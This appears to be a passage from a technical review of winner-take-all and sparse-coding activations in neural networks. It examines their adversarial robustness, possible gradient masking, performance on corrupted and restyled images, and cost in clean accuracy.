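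The first paper also makes the wiring random. In a dense layer, each link from an input to a block has an on/off switch, and in a convolutional layer, each block of competing maps has one. Before training, the probability that a switch is on follows the Indian Buffet Process, a standard prior for models that should use no more features than they need. For block k, this probability is a product of random factors, π_k = u_1·u_2·…·u_k, each between 0 and 1. With the paper's settings, each factor averages one half, so the expected probability is 50% for the first block, 25% for the second and 12.5% for the third. Training raises these probabilities where the data justify it. The network also redraws the switches at test time, which gives it a second source of randomness.

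### Results without adversarial training

Panousis and colleagues first tested fairly small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, mostly with blocks of two units. They averaged the scores from five random draws for each prediction. PGD ran for 500 steps at ε = 0.3 on MNIST and for 200 steps at ε = 0.031 on CIFAR-10. The table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD for the network with an ordinary softmax output.

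| Hidden layers | MNIST, clean | MNIST, PGD | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 99.2% | 8.2% | 86.4% | 7.0% |
| LWTA, fixed winner | 99.3% | 30.2% | not reported | not reported |
| LWTA, fixed winner, random wiring | 99.4% | 89.0% | not reported | not reported |
| LWTA, random winner | 99.2% | 90.0% | 86.7% | 80.4% |
| LWTA, random winner, random wiring | 99.2% | 93.5% | 86.9% | 81.4% |

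For comparison, a much larger, adversarially trained ReLU network scored 87.1% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 47.0% under PGD.

In the third row, random wiring lifted the fixed-winner network from 30.2% to 89.0%, about as far as random winners did. The three other output designs showed the same pattern, reaching between 86.0% and 89.8% with fixed winners and random wiring. The large gains seem to come from randomness of any kind, with competition adding a smaller part. But random wiring also removes some connections, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of randomness.

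Networks with blocks of four units performed badly. On CIFAR-10, one design's accuracy fell from 87.2% to 51.0% on clean images and from 82.6% to 46.0% under PGD. Panousis and colleagues suggest that the layers were too small, since only 4 of 16 units in a layer stayed active. They also found that each unit's average probability of winning was about 25%, and took this as a sign that no unit was clearly favored within a block. However, the average could equally be 25% if each unit won with high probability on a quarter of the images.

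Single-step adversarial training, which perturbs each training image with one gradient step, changed little for the stochastic networks. On CIFAR-10, the version with random winners and wiring went from 81.4% to 82.5% accuracy under PGD, though the second test used only 20 steps. Its clean accuracy fell from 86.9% to 83.0%. The ReLU network rose from 7.0% to 20.0% under PGD and lost 8.4 points on clean images.

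The "Random" attack, one of four in the first paper, feeds the network images made entirely of random pixels and counts how often the network is less than 90% confident in a label. It doesn't measure whether the network still labels a photograph correctly when noise is added.

### Results with adversarial training

The follow-up drops the random wiring and trains 34-layer wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 with PGD-based adversarial training. The paper doesn't give the block size. Each prediction uses a single random draw of the winners. The perturbation budget is ε = 8/255, and the first attack is PGD with 20 steps of 0.007. The ReLU baselines come from an earlier study of the same architectures.

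| Width factor | ReLU, clean | ReLU, PGD | Stochastic LWTA, clean | Stochastic LWTA, PGD | Stochastic LWTA, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.04% | 49.24% | 87.00% | 81.87% | 74.71% |
| 5 | 83.95% | 54.36% | 91.88% | 83.40% | 81.22% |
| 10 | 85.41% | 55.78% | 92.26% | 84.30% | 82.60% |

The best of the other defences in the comparison had 65.88% accuracy under AutoAttack, and it was trained with extra images. A lead of almost 17 points from a new activation function is extraordinary in this field, since the other defences listed start at 53% and differ by small steps.

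Panousis and colleagues knew that random networks need special treatment, so they also ran two versions of automatic PGD that average the gradient over 20 random draws. Accuracy under these attacks was 82.55% and 79.00% for the widest network, and 79.67% and 76.15% for the narrowest. They call the decrease negligible and conclude that the robustness is real.

### Why randomness might protect, and how an attacker can respond

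Suppose a defender has two networks, and one perturbation fools only the first while another fools only the second. If the defender picks a network by coin toss after the attacker has committed to a perturbation, the attack works half the time instead of always. *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) generalises this into a zero-sum game between attacker and model, where the best strategy for both is usually random.

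Choosing between two networks at random gives no protection if a single perturbation fools both. This is a concern for random versions of one trained network, because they share weights. An attacker can search for such a perturbation by averaging the gradient over many draws and following the average, a method called Expectation over Transformation. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used it against a defence that randomly resizes and pads each photograph. The defence's designers had dismissed a similar attack as computationally impossible and reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack. Averaging the gradient reduced accuracy to 0%, even when an attack counted as successful only if the network was wrong in all ten runs.

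Randomness may still make an attack harder. *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, a theoretical analysis from 2022, finds that using more draws to compute an attack makes it stronger but can't fully cancel the effect of the randomness. It also finds that the number of draws at prediction doesn't influence robustness, so the change from five draws to one between the two LWTA papers shouldn't matter much. How much protection remains for a particular network has to be measured.

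Dhillon and colleagues' experiments suggest that randomness alone isn't enough. They tried adding random noise to weights and to activations, and scaling both by random factors. At most perturbation strengths, none of these changes improved on the ordinary network. They left open why their preferred method worked when the others failed.

### The precedent of stochastic activation pruning

That method, stochastic activation pruning, is closely related to stochastic LWTA. It works on a trained network. In each layer, it gives activation j the probability p_j = |h_j| / Σ|h|, makes r draws with replacement, and keeps every activation drawn at least once. It divides each kept activation by its probability of being kept, 1 − (1 − p_j)^r, so that its expected value stays the same.

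For ReLU outputs (3.0, 2.1, 2.0, 0.5, 0.2, 0) and r = 6, the largest value survives about 95% of the time and is scaled to 3.17. The value 0.2 survives only 14% of the time, but is scaled to 1.39 when it does. Strong units usually win, as in stochastic LWTA, but the whole layer competes and the number of winners varies.

On CIFAR-10, Dhillon and colleagues attacked a 20-layer residual network with pixel changes of up to 4 on the 0-to-255 scale. The plain network's accuracy fell from 89.8% to 31.0%. The pruned network's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 76.7% when the attack averaged ten draws per step, but to 50.8% when the perturbations were computed on the plain network. Dhillon and colleagues attributed this difference to the pruned network's gradients being noisy and computationally demanding, though it is also a classic symptom of gradient masking.

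Athalye and colleagues then reported that averaging over ten draws reduced the pruned network's accuracy to 0% at ε = 0.031. But their re-implementation was faulty because it left out the original method's step of averaging predictions over many runs. To keep clean accuracy at about 83%, they had to double the number of draws per layer, which made the network less random than its designers intended.

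*Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (Dhillon and Carlini, 2020) corrected this error. Dhillon had designed the defence, and Carlini had written the faulty code. With the correct settings and each prediction averaged over 100 runs, the old attack steered fewer than half of the images to a chosen wrong label, even with more than 10,000 steps. Perturbations from the plain network succeeded on 70% of images.

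At each step, a combined attack runs the network with its random pruning but computes the gradient as if there were no pruning. This reduced the accuracy to 0.1%.

The defence withstood gradient averaging but gave almost no protection against a better attack. This matters for stochastic LWTA because gradient averaging is its strongest published test.

### Gaps in the tests of stochastic LWTA

The first paper doesn't mention averaging over draws when it describes the attacks, and it contains several signs that they failed. It gives no limit on the size of C&W's changes, and Athalye and colleagues list it as a warning sign when an attack fails even without such a limit. On CIFAR-10, C&W reduced the ReLU network's accuracy to 8% but left the network with random winners and wiring at 86.0%, less than a point below its clean accuracy. The network with blocks of four scored higher after C&W (55%)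 than before it (51.0%). Small test samples or lucky draws could explain the difference, but a working attack would hardly leave accuracy that high.

Panousis and colleagues also plotted the scores for one photograph during a PGD attack. The ReLU network's scores changed steadily until the label flipped, while the stochastic network's fluctuated slightly with no overall change. They interpreted this as a strength, because the attacker can't exploit the gradient. But we would also expect this result if the gradient were masked and images that fool the network still existed.

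They also found that with blocks of two, the winning probabilities were nearly the same for clean and attacked images, which they interpret as a sign of stable features. But the probabilities would also have stayed the same if PGD had failed to find damaging perturbations.

The follow-up's evidence is better but still has gaps. For the widest network, a single attack with averaging reduced accuracy to 79.00%, while all four AutoAttack methods combined reduced it only to 82.60% without averaging, so averaging clearly helped the attacker. The paper reports its two averaged attacks separately, so the share of images that survive both could be anywhere from about 69% to 79%, depending on how much their successes overlap. It also reports no results with more than 20 draws.

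AutoAttack is poorly suited to random networks. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), who modified the software as *AutoAttackFix*, point out that it tests each image with a single run. When the winner is chosen at random, one wrong answer may be a fluke, and the attack then keeps an image that the network usually labels correctly. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) found that AutoAttack, even with ten averaged draws, was much weaker against randomly transformed inputs than a plain averaging attack. A weak attack can make a network look more robust than it is, but an evaluation can also underestimate robustness if it counts each fluke as a success.

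A subtler problem is how the attack differentiates through the random choice of winner. Averaging gradients over draws gives the gradient of the average output only if the winning probabilities don't depend on the input, and in stochastic LWTA they do. In the example block, the first unit's average output is 0.71 × 3.0, or 2.13. Raising the second response slightly makes the first unit win less often, so its average output falls at a rate of 0.62 per unit of increase. An attack that treats each drawn winner as fixed computes this slope as zero, however many draws it averages. An attack that used the training relaxation would capture some of this effect. Neither paper's main text specifies which approach its attacks took.

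The high clean accuracy is another reason for doubt. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images, but the widest stochastic network scored almost 7 points higher on them than its ReLU counterpart. Random winners may improve the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness, or the training attack may have been too weak against them, as probably happened with k-WTA.

This evidence doesn't show that stochastic LWTA is as weak as pruning. Pruning was added to a finished network, so an attacker could use gradients from the original, whereas a stochastic LWTA network is trained with random winner selection from the start and has no original without it. But an attacker could build a substitute by replacing each random draw with its average, so that the example block always outputs (2.13, 0.61), and take gradients from that. Neither paper reports such an attack, or one with perturbations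 transferred from another network.

Passing the usual checks for masked gradients wouldn't prove that the robustness is real either. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presents a counterexample to the common use of Athalye and colleagues' warning signs as a complete test.

Later work has mostly used the activation for purposes other than robustness. *Competing Mutual Information Constraints with Stochastic Competition-based Activations for Learning Diversified Representations* (2022) uses it to make a network's features more varied, *Stochastic Deep Networks with Linear Competing Units for Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (2022) to help networks adapt to new tasks, and *DISCOVER* (2023) to make vision networks easier to interpret. *Rethinking Bayesian Learning for Data Analysis* (2022), an overview, repeats the robustness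 figures. *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022) re-tested several defences and could have provided an independent check, but it did not include stochastic LWTA. Most university groups should be able to run such a test, since Panousis and colleagues released code with both papers and ran the follow-up's experiments on a single graphics card.

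## Tests with changed textures and natural corruptions

Most damage to a deployed classifier's inputs comes from causes such as fog, camera shake, heavy compression or objects in unusual materials, not from attackers. There is evidence that winner selection helps with such inputs, but it is incomplete. Keeping the strongest responses within each feature map raised accuracy on restyled photographs by 6 to 7 points, and sparse-coding layers, in which units compete less strongly, outperformed ordinary layers on noisy photographs. There seem to be no published scores for whole-layer k-WTA on blur, weather or compression.

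### Photographs with the wrong texture

Convolutional networks trained on photographs rely heavily on texture to recognize objects, whereas people rely mostly on shape. A network may classify a cat as an elephant if the cat is shown with an elephant's skin. Li and colleagues suspected that a network's strong responses carry information about shape and its weak ones information about texture. If so, removing the weak responses should make the network rely more on shape.

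They trained ResNet-18 on two non-overlapping ten-class subsets of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. One version had a Top-K layer after the second block, which kept the strongest 20% of responses in each feature map. For the test, they used a style-transfer program to repaint each photograph in the style of an unrelated picture and kept the original label. The figures are averages over three training runs.

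| Network | Restyled images, subset 1 | Restyled images, subset 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet-18 | 49.3% ± 1.5 | 52.4% ± 2.2 |
| Top-K, 20% kept | 55.4% ± 0.8 | 59.7% ± 0.6 |
| Top-K, kept values replaced by their mean | 56.8% ± 1.7 | 53.1% ± 1.0 |

The Top-K gains of 6.1 and 7.3 points are large compared with the variation between runs. Clean accuracy rose by only about 2 points, so a better classifier overall doesn't fully explain them. Restyling lowered the plain network's accuracy by 38.5 points on the first subset and 28.9 on the second, and the Top-K network's by 34.0 and 23.7. The Top-K network therefore still depends heavily on texture, though less than the plain network does.

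The choice of classes may have helped Top-K. Li and colleagues write in one place that they picked the classes at random and in another that they selected ones with visually distinctive shapes. If they selected for shape, the test favours any method that makes a network rely on shape. They also warn that the results could be "drastically different" with another kind of image, another network or another layer. They didn't compare Top-K with training on restyled images, an established remedy for texture bias that they consider computationally demanding.

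### Positions or values

The Top-K layer passes on the position and strength of each response it keeps. For the test in the last row of the table, Li and colleagues separated the two by replacing all the kept values in a map with their average. If a map with four positions holds (9, 8, 7, 1) and K is 2, ordinary Top-K outputs (9, 8, 0, 0) and the averaged version outputs (8.5, 8.5, 0, 0). The next layer still receives the winning positions but not their relative strengths.

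Li and colleagues conclude that the positions matter more than the exact values. The results on the first subset support this, because the averaged network did at least as well as ordinary Top-K. On the second subset, the averaged network lost nearly all of Top-K's gain and finished only 0.7 points above the plain network. Positions alone seem enough to match a plain network on restyled images, but the exact values sometimes help considerably.

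They also put the saving in communication between layers at a factor of 1,000. That figure includes one number per map but leaves out the record of which positions won, which takes one bit per position. With that record included, the saving over ordinary 32-bit values is closer to a factor of 30.

Two further experiments on VGG16 test the original hypothesis about strong and weak responses. In the first, Li and colleagues used a texture-generating program that adjusts an image until pairs of feature maps are active together as often as they are in a target photograph, regardless of where. When they deleted the strongest responses from the target, the generated images lost much of their structure and kept mostly texture. In the second, they adjusted images to reproduce only the strong responses or only the weak ones. The strong responses gave the layout of the scene without its details, and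 the weak ones gave local texture. These results fit the hypothesis well, but the evidence is a set of example pictures that the reader has to judge by eye.

During training, the winning positions in a map also tended to form connected regions that covered parts of an object, although the rule doesn't require this. Li and colleagues suggest that neighbouring positions respond alike because they receive input from overlapping patches of the image. Each winner also has more influence on the loss than a unit in an ordinary layer, so training quickly separates winners that belong to different parts. K then roughly sets the size of the parts, which may be why the best K varies so much.

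### Shape bias can rise while accuracy falls

Li and colleagues also inserted the Top-K step into AlexNet and VGG16 networks that others had already trained, without any retraining. They tested these on cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, say a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. The benchmark has 16 classes and scores a network by its shape bias:

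shape bias = correct shape answers / (correct shape answers + correct texture answers).

For an image with a cat's shape and an elephant's texture, "cat" counts as a correct shape answer and "elephant" as a correct texture answer. If the network answers "clock", the image is excluded from the calculation.

This ratio can therefore rise while the network gets worse. Suppose that on 1,000 images a network gives 200 shape answers, 600 texture answers and 200 that are neither. Its shape bias is 25%. After a change, it gives 150 shape answers, 150 texture answers and 700 that are neither. Its shape bias has doubled to 50%, although it recognises the shape in 50 fewer images.

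Top-K networks that kept 10% or 20% of their responses had a shape bias at least as high as that of leading vision transformers, which generally rely more on shape than convolutional networks do. For some classes, such as bottles and clocks, the right sparsity setting raised the score to the human level. But the confidence intervals are wide, and choosing the setting by its score on the same images would inflate the result.

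For these untrained insertions, the main paper gives only the ratio, not the absolute accuracy. This is a serious gap, because silencing 80 or 90% of the responses in an already trained network could easily lower its accuracy. The restyled-image test is better evidence because it counts correct answers out of all images.

None of this concerns attacks, a distinction Li and colleagues also make. It isn't evidence about pixel noise either, because restyling changes the surface of the whole image in a coordinated way, while noise disturbs each pixel independently.

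### The locally competitive algorithm

k-WTA selects units only by the strength of their activation, so two units that detect almost the same pattern can both win. The locally competitive algorithm (LCA), which Dibbo and colleagues use in their speech networks, avoids this because similar units inhibit each other.

Each unit i has a pattern φ_i, an internal state u_i and an output a_i. The state starts at zero and follows

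τ · du_i/dt = b_i − u_i − Σ_{j≠i} G_ij · a_j.

Here b_i measures how well the pattern matches the input, G_ij measures how similar patterns i and j are, and τ sets the speed. A unit outputs nothing while its state u_i is below a threshold λ. In the usual version, it outputs u_i − λ once its state is above the threshold.

Suppose three units have matches of 2.0, 1.6 and 0.9, and λ is 0.2. The first two units' patterns have a similarity of 0.8, and the third's is unrelated to both. At first all three states rise. The first unit's growing output then lowers the second unit's state until it settles at 1.6 − 0.8 × 1.8 = 0.16, just below the threshold. The final output is (1.8, 0, 0.7). k-WTA with k = 2 would output (2.0, 1.6, 0), so two units would represent the same feature and none would represent the other.

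With this threshold, the output doesn't jump. The result minimises the same quantity as the encoder that Sulam and colleagues analysed. LCA can also use a hard threshold, which passes on the full state once it exceeds λ. This makes the code sparser but brings back the jumps.

According to Kasenbacher, Ehret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP-LCA*, the competition in LCA typically takes hundreds of steps per image, and with a hard threshold it can settle on a poor solution. They trained a small network to predict good starting states. On CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise, they used LCA to clean up each image before passing it to one of three trained classifiers. Their version gave higher accuracy after 200 steps than ordinary LCA after 800, at every noise level. But they compared only the two versions of LCA, so the result doesn't show how much either one improves on using the classifier alone.

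### Benchmarks of common corruptions

CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C are corrupted copies of the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images. The 15 main corruptions fall into four groups, each at five levels of severity:

- noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse)
- blur (defocus, glass, motion and zoom)
- weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness)
- digital changes (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression)

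CIFAR-10-C has four extra corruption types, including speckle noise, and studies differ on whether to count them. *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025), for example, averages over all 19 types.

Researchers often report the mean corruption error (mCE) on ImageNet-C. As *WaveCNet* (2021) explains, it divides a network's error by that of AlexNet, an older network, because some corruptions are harder than others. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7%, or about three-quarters of AlexNet's errors. Two networks that process images at several scales at once scored 73.6% and 73.3%. An ordinary change of architecture can thus lower mCE by about 3 points, which is a useful comparison for any new activation.

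Average accuracy over all the corruptions doesn't show whether a network improved mainly on noise. If a network gains 10 points on each of the three noise types and nothing on the other twelve corruptions, its average rises by 2 points, the same as if it had gained 2 points on every corruption.

### Sparse-coding front ends on noisy photographs

In *LCANets*, Teti, Kenyon and colleagues (2022) replaced only the first layer of a convolutional network with LCA. The later layers receive the sparse code itself rather than an image reconstructed from it. Teti and colleagues tested image recognition on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10-C, and action recognition on the video datasets UCF-101 and HMDB-51. They compared the results with those of plain ResNets, adversarially trained ResNets and VOneResNets, whose first layer imitates the primary visual cortex with hand-designed filters.

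Teti and colleagues' networks were about as accurate as standard ones on clean images and significantly more accurate under various corruptions. Earlier researchers had believed that sparse coding protects against attack, but they had tested it with attacks that used little or no knowledge of the sparse layer. Teti and colleagues computed white-box attacks through their sparse LCA layer and found it "not very robust". Adding the layer to an adversarially trained network, however, improved its results under both corruptions and attacks.

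Dai, Li and colleagues (2022) reported more detailed noise results for a closely related network in *Revisiting Sparse Convolutional Model for Visual Recognition*. They replaced the first convolution of ResNet-18 with a layer that computes the same kind of sparse code by a faster method that takes only two steps, and trained the network on clean images with λ = 0.1. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five severity levels.

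| Corruption | ResNet-18 | Sparse layer, λ = 0.1 | Sparse layer, λ adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, Gaussian | 44.4% | 50.6% | 64.9% |
| CIFAR-10-C, shot | 57.9% | 63.3% | 71.1% |
| CIFAR-10-C, speckle | 62.2% | 67.1% | 71.4% |
| CIFAR-10-C, impulse | 51.7% | 54.1% | 57.5% |
| ImageNet-C, Gaussian | 22.7% | 25.0% | 29.2% |
| ImageNet-C, shot | 21.8% | 24.0% | 27.6% |
| ImageNet-C, impulse | 17.4% | 19.1% | 22.0% |

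The sparse layer alone added 2 to 6 points. Most of the improvement under Gaussian noise came from raising λ at test time, which makes the code sparser. Dai and colleagues base this on a theorem that noise can't add units to the code if the clean code is sparse enough and λ grows in proportion to the noise.

To choose λ, they added noise of the same type to the training images at several strengths. At each strength, they recorded the λ that gave the best accuracy and how much of the input the sparse code failed to reproduce, then fitted a straight line to these pairs. At test time, they measured how much of the noisy images the code failed to reproduce and used the line to choose λ. For Gaussian noise, λ rose from 0.49 at the mildest level to 0.94 at the strongest.

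The method therefore requires knowing the type of noise in advance. The plain ResNet-18 did not use this information, so the middle column is the fairer comparison. For k-WTA, the adapted results still suggest keeping fewer units when the input is noisy. Ahmad and Scheinkman did the opposite and raised k after training. Nobody seems to have tried adjusting k to the amount of noise.

The adapted layer also gained much less under impulse noise on CIFAR-10-C (5.8 points) than under Gaussian noise (20.5). Impulse noise replaces pixel values instead of adding to them, which fits the model less well. Dai and colleagues chose the noise corruptions because the sparse layer suits additive noise, and they left blur, weather and compression out of their main experiments.

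They also tested the networks against PGD at ε = 8/255, which left ResNet-18 with 0.01% accuracy and the sparse network with 0.11%. Tuning λ raised the sparse network's accuracy to 35.18%. This figure doesn't measure white-box robustness, because they computed the attack at λ = 0.1 and changed λ afterwards, so the attack targeted a different network from the one they tested.

### When sparse codes amplify a distortion

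Sparse coding can also reduce robustness. Luther and Seung (2022), in *Sensitivity of sparse codes to image distortions*, found that a slight change to an image of an MNIST digit can greatly change its sparse code. A nearest-neighbour classifier did worse on the codes than on the original pixels. Luther and Seung trace the problem to combinations of active patterns that nearly cancel out.

For example, suppose two active patterns of length 1 have a similarity of 0.98. The difference between them is a faint image of length 0.2. If a distortion adds exactly that image, one value in the code must rise by 1 and the other must fall by 1, a change of length 1.41. The layer has magnified the distortion about sevenfold, even though the same units are active.

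k-WTA can't do this by itself, because its winners pass on their own responses without correcting for each other. Its problem is the jump when two winners swap. The two mechanisms fail in different ways, so the successes of LCA on noisy photographs are only weak evidence for k-WTA.

### Competing units for speech

The speech version by Dibbo and colleagues extends LCA from the first layer to several, but its advantage under background noise came almost entirely from the first. At the strongest noise level, the small LCA network beat the plain one by 7.6 points, and the first LCA layer accounted for 6.8 of them.

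The second layer appeared to make a very large difference under attack. The two attacks, PGD and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), changed the features computed from the sound. FGSM moves every value by the full ε in a single step.

| Network | No attack | FGSM, ε = 0.03 | PGD, ε = 0.01 | PGD, ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 86.6% | 1.7% | 38.2% | 2.5% |
| One LCA layer | 93.9% | 6.2% | 2.8% | 0.5% |
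| Two LCA layers | 95.0% | 41.4% | 58.8% | 56.7% |

The last row looks like gradient masking. PGD can take many steps within the same budget, so it should do at least as much damage as FGSM, yet the network gave far more correct answers under PGD. Tripling PGD's budget lowered accuracy by only 2 points. The network with one LCA layer was easier to fool with PGD than the plain network, which makes the success of two layers harder to believe.

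A black-box attack through a substitute network was too weak to show which network is more robust. At its largest budget, it lowered the plain network's accuracy by only 0.6 points, from 86.6% to 86.0%, and the two-layer network's by 4.5 points, from 95.0% to 90.5%. Dibbo and colleagues count this result in favor of competition because the two-layer network still scored higher, but the plain network lost less accuracy.

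### Blur, weather and compression

There seems to be no published test of whole-layer k-WTA on CIFAR-10-C or ImageNet-C. Li and colleagues' main experiments deal with texture. Cohen and Gilmore used CIFAR-10-C but ran only its noise corruptions. The main evidence beyond noise comes from Teti and colleagues, and it concerns LCA.

Results on noise are a poor substitute for tests on other corruptions, which disturb the competition in different ways. The argument here is reasoned from the activation rules rather than measured. Blur weakens responses to fine detail much more than responses to broad shapes. Take the six outputs used earlier, (3.0, 2.1, 2.0, 0.5, 0.2, −1.0), and suppose the first unit detects a fine edge. If blur halves its response to 1.5 and leaves the others unchanged, k-WTA with k = 2 keeps the second and third units and sets the first to zero, while ReLU still passes on the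 1.5. Unlike random noise, blur weakens the same kind of unit across the whole image, so later layers can't average the error away.

An even haze should do less harm. It lowers the contrast of the whole image, and the response of a filter whose weights add up to zero shrinks in proportion. If every response falls to 60% of its value, the ranking stays the same and so do the k-WTA winners. But ReLU keeps the same units active too, so k-WTA has no advantage. An LCA layer with a fixed λ would lose its weaker units.

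Real fog is uneven, so its effect depends on which units compete. If units compete across the whole layer or within each feature map, those responding to clear parts of the image displace winners in the foggy parts. If only units at the same position compete, as in the second stochastic LWTA paper, nearly the same fog affects all of them and their ranking should mostly hold. JPEG compression removes fine detail and adds false edges at the borders of its 8-by-8 blocks, and units that respond to those edges could win under any of these rules.

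Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2024), in *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, did improve robustness to every group of corruptions by placing a simulation of the early stages of vision before a standard network. Simulating only the stage before the cortex improved robustness by 12.3% in relative terms, and adding a model of the primary visual cortex raised the gain to 18.5%, though clean accuracy fell slightly. A winner-take-all network would have to be compared with front ends like this one as well as with a plain ResNet.

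The missing tests would be easy to run because the corrupted images are public and Xiao and colleagues released trained networks. But the results would mostly apply to networks trained on small, clean datasets. Images from the web already include plenty of blur and JPEG artifacts, so *LAION-C*, a newer benchmark for models trained on such images, uses other distortions.

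## The cost in accuracy on clean data

Winner selection usually lowers accuracy on clean inputs, as one would expect, because it discards most of what a layer computes. The loss ranges from about 12 percentage points to almost nothing, and in a few experiments the sparse network scored higher than the ordinary one.

### Clean accuracies side by side

Where layers kept different shares of their units, the table lists the shares in order from the first layer.

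| Study | Data and network | Training | Rule and share kept | ReLU | With selection | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Ordinary | k-WTA, 20% | 92.9% | 91.7% | −1.2 |
| | | | k-WTA, 10% | 92.9% | 89.3% | −3.6 |
| | | | LWTA, 20% | 92.9% | 84.6% | −8.3 |
| | | | LWTA, 10% | 92.9% | 82.8% | −10.1 |
| | | Adversarial | k-WTA, 20% | 83.5% | 81.4% | −2.1 |
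| | | | k-WTA, 10% | 83.5% | 78.9% | −4.6 |
| | | | LWTA, 10% | 83.5% | 71.4% | −12.1 |
| | SVHN, ResNet-18 | Ordinary | k-WTA, 10% | 95.1% | 92.6% | −2.5 |
| | MNIST, three-layer | Ordinary | k-WTA, 10% | 99.4% | 99.3% | −0.1 |
| Ahmad and Scheinkman | MNIST, one convolutional layer | Ordinary | k-winners, 9.3% and 33.3% | 99.14% | 98.41% | −0.7 |
| | MNIST, two convolutional layers | Ordinary | k-winners, 8.7%, 29.3% and 14.3% | 99.31% | 99.09% | −0.2 |
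| | Speech, two convolutional layers | Ordinary | k-winners, 9.5%, 12.5% and 10% | 96.37% | 96.65% | +0.3 |
| Li and colleagues | ImageNet subset 1, ResNet-18 | Ordinary | Top-K in one layer, 20% | 87.8% | 89.4% | +1.6 |
| | ImageNet subset 2, ResNet-18 | Ordinary | Top-K in one layer, 20% | 81.3% | 83.4% | +2.1 |

Small differences in accuracy near 100% can mean a large change in the number of errors. On the 10,000 MNIST test images, Ahmad and Scheinkman's dense network with one convolutional layer made 86 errors and the sparse one made 159. With two convolutional layers, the dense network made 69 errors and the sparse one made 91.

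Xiao and colleagues don't report how much accuracy varied between training runs, so it is hard to tell how much of a one-point difference is due to chance. On speech, the 0.3-point gain is smaller than the dense network's standard deviation of 0.37 points.

With adversarial training, k-WTA doesn't always reduce clean accuracy. Using TRADES, k-WTA at γ = 0.2 scored 80.4% on clean CIFAR-10 images, compared with 79.7% for ReLU. But the re-tests suggest that the training attack was too weak against k-WTA. If so, the k-WTA networks had an easier training task than the ReLU networks, which could have raised their clean accuracy and hidden part of the drop in accuracy caused by k-WTA.

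### Why the cost varies

The number of layers that select winners probably explains much of the difference between the results of Xiao and colleagues and those of Li and colleagues. Both used ResNet-18 and reported results with 20% of responses kept. Xiao and colleagues replaced all 17 of the network's ReLUs, while Li and colleagues added one Top-K step and left the ReLUs in place. The two studies also used different datasets and grouped competitors differently, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the number of layers.

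Li and colleagues don't explain why accuracy rose. Each of their networks learned only ten classes, and a single sparse layer may have reduced overfitting, the tendency to memorise details of the training images that don't carry over to new ones. Replacing the kept responses with their mean lowered clean accuracy to 84.9% and 75.5% on the two subsets, well below the plain network in both cases. The strengths of the responses therefore matter on clean images, even where their positions alone are enough to match a plain network on restyled ones.

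Accuracy depends at least as much on which units compete as on how many win. At γ = 0.1, LWTA lowered the accuracy of the ordinarily trained ResNet-18 by 6.5 points more than k-WTA did, although both kept a tenth of the units. LWTA keeps one unit from every group of ten, even when all ten respond weakly. If responses were independent, the chance that a group of ten includes at least one of the layer's top tenth would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. LWTA would then keep only 65% of the responses that k-WTA keeps, and the rest of the responses it keeps would be weaker.

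The loss in accuracy also grew with the difficulty of the task. At γ = 0.1, Xiao and colleagues' networks lost 0.1 percentage points on MNIST, 2.5 on SVHN and 3.6 on CIFAR-10. Part of this pattern comes from measuring in percentage points, since the number of errors rose by about half on both SVHN and CIFAR-10. The loss on MNIST may also have been small partly because that network had only three layers.

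Results for three architectures on CIFAR-10, all with ordinary training, don't clearly show that wider layers reduce the loss of accuracy on clean data. In principle they should, because keeping 10% of a wider layer leaves more winners.

| Network | ReLU | k-WTA, γ = 0.2 | k-WTA, γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 92.9% | 91.7% | 89.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | 93.6% | 93.3% | 90.5% |
| Wide residual network | 93.4% | 92.7% | 88.6% |

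The wide residual network lost less accuracy than ResNet-18 at γ = 0.2 but more at γ = 0.1. Results from Ahmad and Scheinkman's two sparse speech networks suggest that the number of winners may matter more than their share of the layer. The networks' dense layers differ in width, but each keeps about 100 units active during training, and clean accuracy was almost the same, at 96.65% and 96.57%.

### The steep drop below γ = 0.1

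Xiao and colleagues report that lowering γ has little effect on clean accuracy until about 0.1, and that accuracy then falls drastically. "Little effect" understates the losses of 2.4 to 4.1 points in the table above as γ drops from 0.2 to 0.1. They attribute the difficulty at small γ to each image passing through a much smaller network, which can represent less.

A rough calculation shows why the loss might accelerate. The first layer of ResNet-18 has 64 channels at each of 1,024 image positions. If winners fell at random, the chance that a given position had no winner in any channel would be (1 − γ)⁶⁴, which is 0.1% at γ = 0.1, 4% at γ = 0.05 and 27% at γ = 0.02. Real winners cluster where the image has strong contrast, which leaves more positions empty. Later filters combine several neighbouring positions and can fill small gaps, but they can't recover a faint part of an object if that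 part has no winners.

As γ decreases, the share of connections in use falls faster than the share of active units. A weight between two dense layers affects the result only when the units at both ends are active. If the winners in the two layers were independent, the share of weights in use would be γ², or 4% at γ = 0.2, 1% at γ = 0.1 and 0.25% at γ = 0.05. During training, the error signal travels back through the same few connections, so each weight is also updated on fewer examples.

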